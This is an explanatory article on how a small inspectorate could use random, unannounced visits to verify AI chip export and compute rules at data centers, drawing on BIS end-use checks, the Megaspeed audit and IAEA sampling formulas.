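# Random inspection of data centers by a small inspectorate

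## What would inspectors check, and how few are there?

Random inspection lets a small team police many sites. The team visits a sample without notice and relies on the other sites knowing that they could be next. Tax offices and customs services have long worked this way. In AI governance, the sites are data centers, and the important items inside them are AI chips, the specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models.

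Governments that want rules on AI keep coming back to these chips because there is little else they can physically control. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in secret. Chips are expensive, carry serial numbers, and need power and cooling, and building a leading model takes thousands of them running for months. A rule about compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, is therefore also a rule about equipment that inspectors can examine in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret buildings. They argue that the supply chain is narrow and that hidden data centers may be hard to spot. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which many separate data centers work on one model, so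 no single building need look suspicious.

### Where the chips are, and what they are doing

A verifier (the state, agency or international body that checks compliance) may want to check where the chips are or what they are doing, and these are very different jobs.

Location is easier to check. The inspected company or state declares how many chips a site holds and hands over their serial numbers. The inspector counts the racks, opens some of them, and checks the serial numbers against the list. Seals on the cabinets and cameras on the exits then monitor the site between visits. Scher and Thiergart think inspections with counting and cameras could start immediately, since they need no new technology. But inspectors would need permission to enter, which may be politically difficult to get.

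Checking how the chips are used is much harder, because a rack training a forbidden model looks like one answering customers' questions. Power meters show how heavily the chips are being used, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings would reliably separate one kind of work from another when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, but logs hold more information. The operator can keep a registry of what each chip did and when, and the verifier can test the registry by re-running some of the listed jobs on computers that both sides trust. This method, called compute accounting, aims only to show that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation to have taken place in them.

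Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. Verified logs account for 6.9 million of them, and a forbidden training run (the computation that produces a model) would need 2 million. The remaining 300,000 chip-hours are too few for that run, so inspectors don't need to find out what they were used for. But seven such sites would have 2.1 million unexplained chip-hours between them, which could be enough if the training were distributed across the sites. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that sites of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

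One of their favored proposals limits how chips can be used through the hardware setup, which an inspector can see. It puts the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a very slow link to the outside. Such a group can still answer text queries, but it cannot efficiently take part in a big training run. Checking this takes physical access and some monitoring of the equipment, but the inspector doesn't need to see any code.

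Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the whole problem in a way that shows how much of it lies outside any one visit. The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of compute follow the rules, that the work of known data centers is all accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips. They describe six fairly independent ways of gathering evidence:

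- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors for things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Interviews and whistleblower programs could start soonest. The technical methods, in their judgment, will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. For now, an inspector at a data center can readily check whether the chips are there but would struggle to determine what they were used for last month.

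### Which rules need checking

Export controls are the rules that already have inspectors. The United States requires a license to send its most advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces this. Its officials carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is located and used as its license or sale terms require.

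For chips, the main worry behind such a visit has been that the server has gone to China. Since November 19, 2026, the data center's customers have mattered too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new rule. Exporters now also need a license for advanced chips bound for a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The obligation continues after delivery, so if a data center takes on such a customer two years later, its operator must get a license then.

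Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount of computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit width of its operations. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. An H100 rates at about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Even if an officer finds every chip in its proper place, somebody still has to establish who rents those 760, in a building that may hold 100,000. Because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, what the customer is computing can also matter.

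The same rule extends the older, location-based licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid this requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions.

The second family of rules covers reporting. A domestic rule might require a company to tell its own government about, for example, a training run above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart point to the EU's AI Act and to US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, as policies that took the size of training runs into account. Inspectors would check whether a report is true and complete. A government can give its inspectors a legal right to enter sites in its own country, a right that an export officer in a foreign country usually lacks.

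International limits on training exist only as proposals. A typical one would forbid any training run above an agreed number of operations (FLOP). Baker and colleagues also consider rules under which a developer would have to test how useful a new model is to weapons-builders before deploying it widely. The party that might cheat under such limits is a state, with a state's money and secrecy, and both reports hold that verification has to work against it.

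### The inspectors

In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers abroad, in ten cities. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* called this "far too few to enforce export controls worldwide" and asked for 18 more. A year later, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs the bureau, testified that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked Congress for enough money to have 65. (The two documents use different job titles, so the counts may not match exactly.) For the whole enforcement unit, at home and abroad, the fiscal year 2027 request would raise the budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of positions from 299 to 669. Kessler thinks the work needs a unit "orders of magnitude larger", so even this increase would fall short.

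The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, up from a little over 1,440 in 60 countries the year before. Only 54 took place before the bureau decided on a license, and the other 1,786 followed up on goods that had already shipped. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks, or some 1,620. If 12 officers did them, each did about 135, or between two and three a week, in addition to traveling. At that pace, an officer can confirm that a company exists and that the crates arrived, but can't read a hundred thousand serial numbers in the two days or so available for each check.

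The total also covers everything else BIS controls, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, so AI chips account for only some of it. The bureau processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or about 17 for every check. The comparison is loose because a license can cover several shipments and many exports need no license.

When an inspection finds something suspicious, agents in the United States have to follow up. A finding in Johor would have added to the caseload of BIS field agents, who were carrying an average of 23 cases each in 2025. Agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who work on similar matters typically had 6 to 10.

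Treaties have created inspectorates, notably the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. No such body exists for AI chips, so an international limit on AI training would start with no inspectors of its own.

### The sites and the chips

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a research organization that follows the AI industry. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* covered 99 large AI data centers, which its staff study through satellite images, permits and other evidence. Each "data center" can be a campus of one or more buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with the same owner or operator. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites then on the list held 44% of the world's AI compute. A separate Epoch database has more than 500 chip clusters and supercomputers,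 though some of these will overlap with the large sites.

To add up chips of different makes, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains, this means dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A recent Google chip counts as about 2.3. The five largest sites by this measure are all in the United States:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power capacity for computing (MW) |
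|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Together, the five campuses hold about 4.85 million H100-equivalents and 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts of computing power capacity at all 99 sites, or 28%. If power is a fair stand-in for compute, and the 99 sites hold a little under half of the world's AI compute, then these five campuses hold about an eighth of the world total. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that a few campuses hold a large share of AI compute.

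Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. A verifier would deal with these five companies for most of the stock. Compute is also concentrated geographically, with 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The remaining 18% or so is spread over the rest of the world, where most of BIS's overseas posts are and smuggling routes tend to run.

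A small team could easily visit every large site, since 99 visits a year is a small fraction of the 1,840 checks that BIS already does. Checking the chips inside would be much harder. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, or 800,000 for each of the 25 officials BIS had overseas in mid-2026. A verifier would also need the manufacturers' own sales records, because public estimates are too imprecise to serve as a register. Most of Epoch's uncertainty ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and an error of just 10% in the world total would be 2 million chips.

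The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. BIS roughly doubled its overseas staff between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which is fast for a government agency but slower than the growth in chip computing power. Some of that growth comes from faster chips and bigger campuses, so the number of sites to visit is probably rising more slowly than the computing power inside them. This helps a team whose main cost is travel but does little for one that has to count chips.

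### Rates, probabilities and lists

Inspectors cannot examine everything, so they draw samples. The sampling frame is the list they draw from. The inspection rate is the share of sites or chips they examine in a stated period. The detection probability is the chance that they find a violation within a stated period, if one occurs.

Suppose a country has 100 declared sites, meaning data centers that their owners have reported and that are on the inspectors' list. Inspectors visit 10 a year, chosen at random, so the inspection rate is 10%. At one site, the operator has secretly sold some of the chips. If a visit always exposes this, the detection probability is 10% for one year and about 27% over three years, with a new random draw each year. If a visit exposes it only half the time, the yearly probability falls to 5%, even though the inspection rate is still 10%. If the operator keeps forbidden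 chips at an undeclared 101st site, the probability that these visits find them is zero, because inspectors choose only from the list of declared sites (the sampling frame).

It also matters whether the inspection rate is measured by sites or by power capacity. A team that visited only the five sites in the table above would cover 5% of Epoch's sites but 28% of their power capacity. However, if it returned to the same five every year, the operators of the other 94 would soon realize that they would not be inspected.

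## How have inspections of data centers gone so far?

The main government inspectors with experience checking exported AI chips are BIS officers, who carry out end-use checks under a procedure designed for all kinds of goods. Sellers and buyers have also counted chips themselves. The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia servers. BIS agents have checked it and Nvidia has audited it, but nobody has published a complete count of its chips.

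### How an end-use check works

The fullest public description of these checks is in the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a Senate staff report that draws on briefings by BIS officials. An officer visits the intended recipient of the goods or a distributor, checks that the company is genuine and that the goods arrived, and finds out whether the company still has them, has used them up or has sent them to another country.

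Officers posted abroad cover the region around their own city. For countries outside these regions, BIS sends a "Sentinel" team of two agents, who usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. If they work together, they have about an hour and a half for each check, including travel, compared with about two days for an officer posted abroad. In 2024 these trips had no separate budget line, and BIS could visit each of these countries only once every two or three years.

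BIS chooses its targets by risk, using its own license files, data from other agencies and open sources. Nothing public suggests that it picks any at random. Its tools for spotting risk were poor in 2024, when Senate staff found that a search of the licensing database for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". Checks also depend on where officers can easily go. Four large US chipmakers' exports to Armenia, a known route to Russia, were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. BIS made 1,304 checks over diversion to Russia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and five of them were in Armenia.

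American officers cannot enter a building by force in another country, so a check needs the host government's tolerance and, in practice, the company's cooperation. China also requires its Ministry of Commerce to arrange the visits, under a 2004 understanding with the United States, and this gives the company notice. BIS does not seem to have published a standard for how much warning companies in other countries get. It does have some leverage over governments that stall. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can move to put the company on its Unverified List, which is for companies whose good faith it could not confirm. After another 60 days, it can move to put the company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. But those two periods add up to about four months, which is long enough to empty a data center.

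Officers record each check as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. Favorable means that they detected no violation, and unfavorable means that they found one or that the company gave false information. Unverified means that they could not tell, for instance because they could not find the company or trace the goods. In 2024, officials told the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that about 25% of checks were unfavorable or unverified. At that rate, about 460 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025 would have been unfavorable or unverified.

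After an unfavorable result, BIS puts the foreign company on a watch list and examines its license applications more closely. It may also refuse a license or add the company to one of the two public lists. Agents in the United States also visit the exporter to find out what it knew. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an exporter that shipped, for example, $100 million of servers to a front company could be fined up to $200 million. The Senate staff complained that BIS had not imposed fines large enough to change companies' behavior.

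BIS can't use the 25% to estimate how common violations are, because its officers went where they already expected trouble. It would need some random checks for that, though not many. Suppose BIS chose the buyers for 100 of its 1,840 yearly checks at random, and 10 of those checks went badly. It could then estimate the rate among all the buyers on its list to within about six percentage points.

### The Megaspeed case

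Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in data centers in Southeast Asia and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026), such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. But US officials suspect that some of the chips themselves ended up in China. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling.

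According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials made an in-person check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The in-person check came at least five months, and perhaps well over a year, after the investigation began.

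The two departments did not disclose what the agents found, or whether they counted any chips. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found only two employees there, according to Grunewald. If the agents went to the same office, there may have been few chips to count. At least some of the hardware was in Malaysia, where Singaporean police have no authority. Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in the same month as the check. If Nvidia did so before the check, the company had a warning.

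Nvidia counted Megaspeed's chips later in 2025, at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion. According to Grunewald, who relies on Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia located about 86,000 of them, or 63%, and failed to find the other 50,000.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) also follows Bloomberg but describes the gap differently. In this version, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. An inspector would treat these as different problems. In the first version, Nvidia knew about the chips but couldn't find them. In the second, they were missing from the list, so an auditor could have found every listed chip and still overlooked more than a third of the total. The second version fits better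 with Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.

Timing may explain some of the gap too. Stanciuc cites Malaysian import data showing that Megaspeed brought in at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, in November 2025 alone. If the total of 136,000 includes these chips, and Nvidia's auditors visited before they arrived, they would account for about a third of the missing chips without any smuggling to China. It would still be unclear how they reached Megaspeed five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company.

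Nvidia then checked more warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without giving a number. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, has said that Nvidia "counted every one". If "substantially" all meant 99%, 1,360 chips would still be missing. If those were H100s, their combined computing power would be nearly twice the amount that BIS now treats as significant when a data center supplies it to Chinese companies.

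Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of the eight said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. There could be an innocent reason. An operator that leases space to a middleman may not know whose servers are there, or the hardware may have moved since the visit. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg. A government that receives such a list can call all eight operators in a morning, and should do so before relying on the audit.

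Asking Nvidia to do the counting made sense, since a chip company can recognize its own hardware and the government needs fewer staff. But Nvidia was auditing a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its products, and a large shortfall would have raised questions about Nvidia's sales. Auditors in other industries have similar conflicts, and experiments suggest that these affect what they report.

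The next count has the same weakness. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The firm is working for the company whose chips it is counting. The census would be worth much more if the firm checked the chips against serial numbers supplied by Nvidia and the server makers, because a count alone will show which chips Megaspeed has but not which are missing.

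The right total to check against is also unclear. Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) puts the contracts in the company's records at almost three times the value of the reported imports. The contracts do not prove that the chips were delivered, and the records do not show that any hardware reached China. As of early December 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments were still investigating Megaspeed and other companies. Nvidia has received a subpoena but is not the focus of the investigation.

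BIS went to Megaspeed because something looked wrong, which is a sensible way to use scarce visits. In most of the alleged smuggling cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for. One Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country with only a few hundred. An analyst with the order book and the electricity figures could spot that without a site visit. Investigations that begin with suspicion also produce cases. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count seventeen people charged in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

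However, a smuggler can learn what looks suspicious. If it places modest orders under several company names, it will attract little attention, and it will have almost no chance of a visit if BIS visits only suspicious companies. If BIS also checked some companies at random, every company on the list would have reason to worry about a visit.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make checks on exported chips routine. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad, so that the government can tell if someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be an inspection rather than a feature built into the chip. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With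 the Chip Security Act*).

These audits are one of about four options. The others include attestations by the company and signals that show roughly where a chip is, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Department of Commerce would decide which options to require and would need to require only one, so the Act could lead to thousands of inspections or none.

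Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal background, objects to the word "periodic". It does not have to mean regular intervals, but it does not require surprise either, and a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out first. The criticism is fair, but how much it matters depends on the violation. If the chips have gone to China, a scheduled inventory can still work fairly well, because the company would have to bring the same chips back for the day or fake their serial numbers. But if the chips are in the right place and a forbidden customer is using them, the operator can cut the customer off before a scheduled inspection and reconnect it afterward.

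Even when inspectors are checking for missing chips, a company that knows the audit date knows how long it has until the next check. Chips removed the day after an annual audit can be gone for a year before anyone notices. The wording that Rehman quotes would not prevent Commerce from making the visits random when it writes the detailed rules.

Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Commerce would have a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. If the Act became law this month, those requirements might not apply until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until about the end of 2030, since Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

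Another clause would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be mandatory. For random inspection, this clause may matter more than the audit clause, because inspectors could draw their sample from the record. Without it, they have to rely on the kind of sales list that may have left out 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips.

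The chip industry's main public objection has been to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The objection is hard to apply to on-site audits, since counting servers is an old technique, but BIS has few people to carry them out.

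On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States must adopt software that can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

The bill now looks likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose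 approval the package needed.

As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which may differ from the March version. Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Commerce could probably still choose between the two.

### Checking customers as well as chips

Compliance with the BIS rule of November 19, 2026 on remote access depends on who is using the chips, so even a perfect count of Megaspeed's chips would not show whether the company complies. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The applications could help inspectors by giving BIS a list of data centers that admit to having large Chinese customers. Sampling the data centers that did not apply would be harder.

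An inspector now has to find out who the customers are and who owns them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", including into direct and indirect ownership. Ownership can be hard to determine. For example, Megaspeed is nominally Singaporean, but Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Checking this means reading contracts, company registers and loan agreements, much of which is desk work that suits a team that cannot travel much.

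An inspector would also have to examine how sites connect and how work moves between them, which can't be learned by counting racks. This is because the rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. Suppose an operator gives Chinese customers 700 H100s at each of ten sites, so that each site is below the threshold of roughly 760. If the sites are linked, the operator is supplying 7,000 H100s and needs a license, but otherwise it may not need one.

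Customers can also change much faster than hardware. An operator could be below the threshold on the day of a visit and above it a week later, so inspectors would need usage records for the whole period since the last visit.

The rule also depends on what the exporter knew at the time of the transaction. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable and willful avoidance of the facts. When BIS finds that an exporter has broken the rules unwittingly, it tells the company what went wrong and that it expects more care. Officials use the phrase "knowledge them up" for this. Even an inconclusive inspection is useful, because if inspectors warn a seller that a customer seems to be serving a Chinese parent company, the seller will find it much harder to plead ignorance over the next shipment.

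## How many sites must be visited to catch a violation?

BIS sends its officers where it already expects violations. If it also wanted to visit data centers at random, it would have to decide how many visits are enough. That depends mainly on how many sites are breaking the rule, which inspectors don't know in advance.

### The chance of missing every violator

Suppose a verifier picks sites at random from a declared list of 500, without repeats. Assume for now that a visit to a violating site always exposes the violation. The verifier wants a 90% chance of finding at least one violating site.

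If five of the 500 sites are in violation, 184 visits are enough to keep the chance of missing all five under the 10% limit. That leaves 316 sites unvisited, and the verifier fails only if all five violators are among them. The chance that the first violator is among them is 316/500. If it is, 315 of the other 499 sites are also unvisited, so the chance for the second is 315/499, and so on down to 312/496 for the fifth. The product of the five fractions is 0.0997. With 183 visits, it would be just over 0.1.

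For N sites, n visits and d violators, the same reasoning gives the hypergeometric formula for finding none:

chance of a miss = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

When there are few violators on a long list, the fractions are nearly equal. Treating each of them as (N − n)/N turns the product into (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives a formula that fits on a pocket calculator:

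n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For five violators, 0.1^(1/5) is 0.631, so n is about 500 × 0.369, or 184.5, which rounds up to 185. That is one visit more than necessary. The shortcut errs toward too many visits because the later fractions are a little smaller than the first. The IAEA uses this formula to plan its nuclear inspections. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that it exceeds the exact answer by at most three in any case relevant to that work.

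The exact numbers of visits for the 500-site list are:

| Sites in violation | Visits for a 20% chance | Visits for a 50% chance | Visits for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 5 | 22 | 65 | 184 |
| 1 | 100 | 250 | 450 |

With 50 violators, each visit has about a one in ten chance of finding one, and the verifier needs to find only one. After ten visits, the chance of having missed them all is about one in three. With a single violator, the chance of finding it equals the share of sites visited, so a 90% chance requires visiting 90% of the sites. Piepel and Brouns (1982) found the same pattern in *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification*, which compared sampling with checking every container in US nuclear stores. Sampling did nearly as well when many containers were defective and the inspectors' methods were good.

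A verifier can also visit sites in random order and stop at the first violation. On average this takes about 10 visits if 50 sites are in violation, 84 if five are, and 250 if only one is.

If inspectors visit 22 sites and find no violations, they have good evidence against widespread cheating but little evidence that there are no violators at all. They would have had a 91% chance of catching at least one of 50 violators, but only a 20% chance of catching at least one of five and a 4% chance of catching a lone violator.

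The number of visits needed depends mostly on the share of sites in violation. If 10% of sites are in violation, 22 visits give a 90% chance of finding at least one violator, whether the list has 500 sites or 50,000. If the number of violators is fixed, however, they get harder to find as the list grows. With five violators among 1,000 sites, the same chance requires 369 visits. An inspectorate can therefore stay small as the industry grows if it is looking for common cheating, but not if it is looking for a single secret project.

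### Choosing the number to plan for

The formula needs a value for d, and the IAEA has a sensible way of choosing one. It starts from the smallest violation that would matter, rather than a guess at how many people cheat. For nuclear material, this is a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), planners divide this quantity by the average amount in each item and round up to get the smallest number of items that a violator would have to tamper with.

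*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented but realistic enrichment plant with 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each holding 60 kg of uranium-235. To get a significant quantity, which is 75 kg, a violator would have to take material from at least two cylinders, so d is 2. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it labels low, medium and high. Here, that means sampling 53, 147 or 342 cylinders.

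For data centers, suppose that a violation matters only if it involves 50,000 chips, and that each of the 500 sites could hide at most 10,000. The violator then needs at least five sites, and 184 visits give a 90% chance of catching it. If the rule concerned only violations of 500,000 chips, the violator would need 50 sites and 22 visits would do. If it concerned violations of 10,000 chips, the verifier would need 450. A government that lowers the threshold in a compute rule may therefore be multiplying the work of its inspectors without noticing. (The same method works for the chips in a training run, with chips in place of sites.)

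### Adding up over time

Most inspectorates spread their visits over the year, so a longer violation is more likely to be caught. Suppose the team visits 10 of the 500 sites each month, chosen at random each time. Each site then has a 2% chance of a visit in any month. If a site is in violation for six months, the probability of detection is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. For twelve months it is about 22%. The team would need nine and a half years to have a 90% chance of catching one site that stays in violation.

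Inspectors are again much more likely to catch at least one violator when there are several. If five sites are in violation for the same six months, the chance of finding at least one is about 46%, and over twelve months it is about 70%.

If the team never repeated a site within the year, it would reach 120 different sites and have a 24% chance of catching the lone violator, instead of 22%. But an operator who had a visit in January would know that it was safe until the following year, and that drawback seems to outweigh a gain of two percentage points. The IAEA schedules some inspections at random dates and times, with short notice to the site. According to Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021), in *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, one purpose is to provide assurance that declared plants are not doing undeclared work.

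The chance of catching a violation depends on how long the evidence lasts, which the IAEA calls the persistence time. This can be longer than the violation itself. If a forbidden use of chips goes on for six months and leaves no trace afterward, the team has six monthly chances to find it. If the operator must keep reliable logs for another six months, the team has twelve. The detection probability then rises from 11% to 22%, about the same gain as doubling the number of inspectors. Requiring logs is probably much cheaper than hiring inspectors, but it only works if the operator can't falsify them.

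The same arithmetic applies to items that move. *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations*, a study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, relates the chance of detection at nuclear fuel plants to how often inspectors come and how long each kind of material stays. Servers that pass through a warehouse in two weeks would be hard to catch with monthly visits, even if every visit were thorough.

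### Visits that miss the violation

Inspectors can miss a violation at a site they visit. Let q be the chance that a visit to a violating site reveals the violation. If there is only one violator, the detection probability is the chance of visiting its site multiplied by q. If there are several, the number of visits needed is approximately the number that would be needed if inspectors never missed a violation, divided by q, and this approximation is good.

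If a visit to a violating site has only a 50% chance of detecting the violation (q = 0.5), catching at least one of 50 violators takes about 45 visits instead of 22, and catching at least one of five takes about 369 instead of 184. The target cannot be met for a lone violator, because visiting every site on the list once would give only a 50% chance of catching it. With 10 visits a month, the chance of catching a six-month violation at one site falls from 11% to about 6%.

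Returning to the same site helps if inspectors missed the violation by chance, such as by opening the wrong cabinets. It helps much less if their method can't detect the violation. For example, if an operator can make forbidden training look like ordinary work on the power meter, a second set of power readings will be as misleading as the first.

A small team also has to choose between many quick visits and fewer thorough ones. Suppose a one-day visit exposes a violation 30% of the time and a two-day visit exposes it 80% of the time. With 200 inspector-days, the team could make 200 short visits, which are worth about 60 visits certain to expose a violation, or 100 long visits, which are worth about 80. The longer visits are better, even before counting the travel they save. If the second day raised the chance of exposing a violation only from 30% to 50%, the short visits would be better,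 as long as travel took little time.

The chance of noticing a violation also depends on its size. In the IAEA procedure that Bevill and colleagues describe, an item counts as defective if its measured content differs from the declared amount by more than three times the measurement method's typical error. A method with a 15% error will therefore flag a cylinder only if about 45% of the contents seem to be missing, while one with a 0.1% error can flag a loss of 0.3%. A violator who takes a little from many cylinders makes each theft harder to notice but gives the inspectors more chances to find one.

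Spreading missing chips over more sites can raise or lower the chance of catching a violation. Suppose 50,000 chips are missing from the 500-site list and inspectors make 100 visits. If the chips came from five sites, each is missing 10,000, and q, the chance that a visit to a violating site detects the violation, might be 0.9. The inspectors would then have about a 63% chance of finding a violation. If the chips came from 50 sites, each is missing only 1,000, and q might be 0.05. The chance falls to about 40%, although ten times as many sites are in violation. If q were 0.2 at those 50 sites, the chance would be 87%. IAEA planners calculate the detection probability for many possible numbers of defective items and report the lowest, which is the prudent figure to use.

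Nuclear inspectors also combine methods. In the enrichment example, they measure 25 of the 500 enriched cylinders with the rough instrument, 12 with one with a 2% error, and 7 with the most precise one. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, show how to calculate the sample size for each instrument, with smaller samples for the more sensitive ones. Data center inspectors could do something similar by counting racks at most of the sites they visit, reading serial numbers at some, and re-running logged jobs at a few.

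### Choosing sites, then chips

At a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors have to sample again, drawing racks or chips within the site they have already drawn. This is called two-stage sampling. The hypergeometric formula applies at both stages, and the second stage gives a value for q.

If 100 of the 10,000 chips at a violating site are missing, inspectors who check 228 chips chosen at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, so q is 0.9. If half the chips were missing, checking four would be enough. As with the Megaspeed census, the inspectors need to start from a list of serial numbers, not from the racks.

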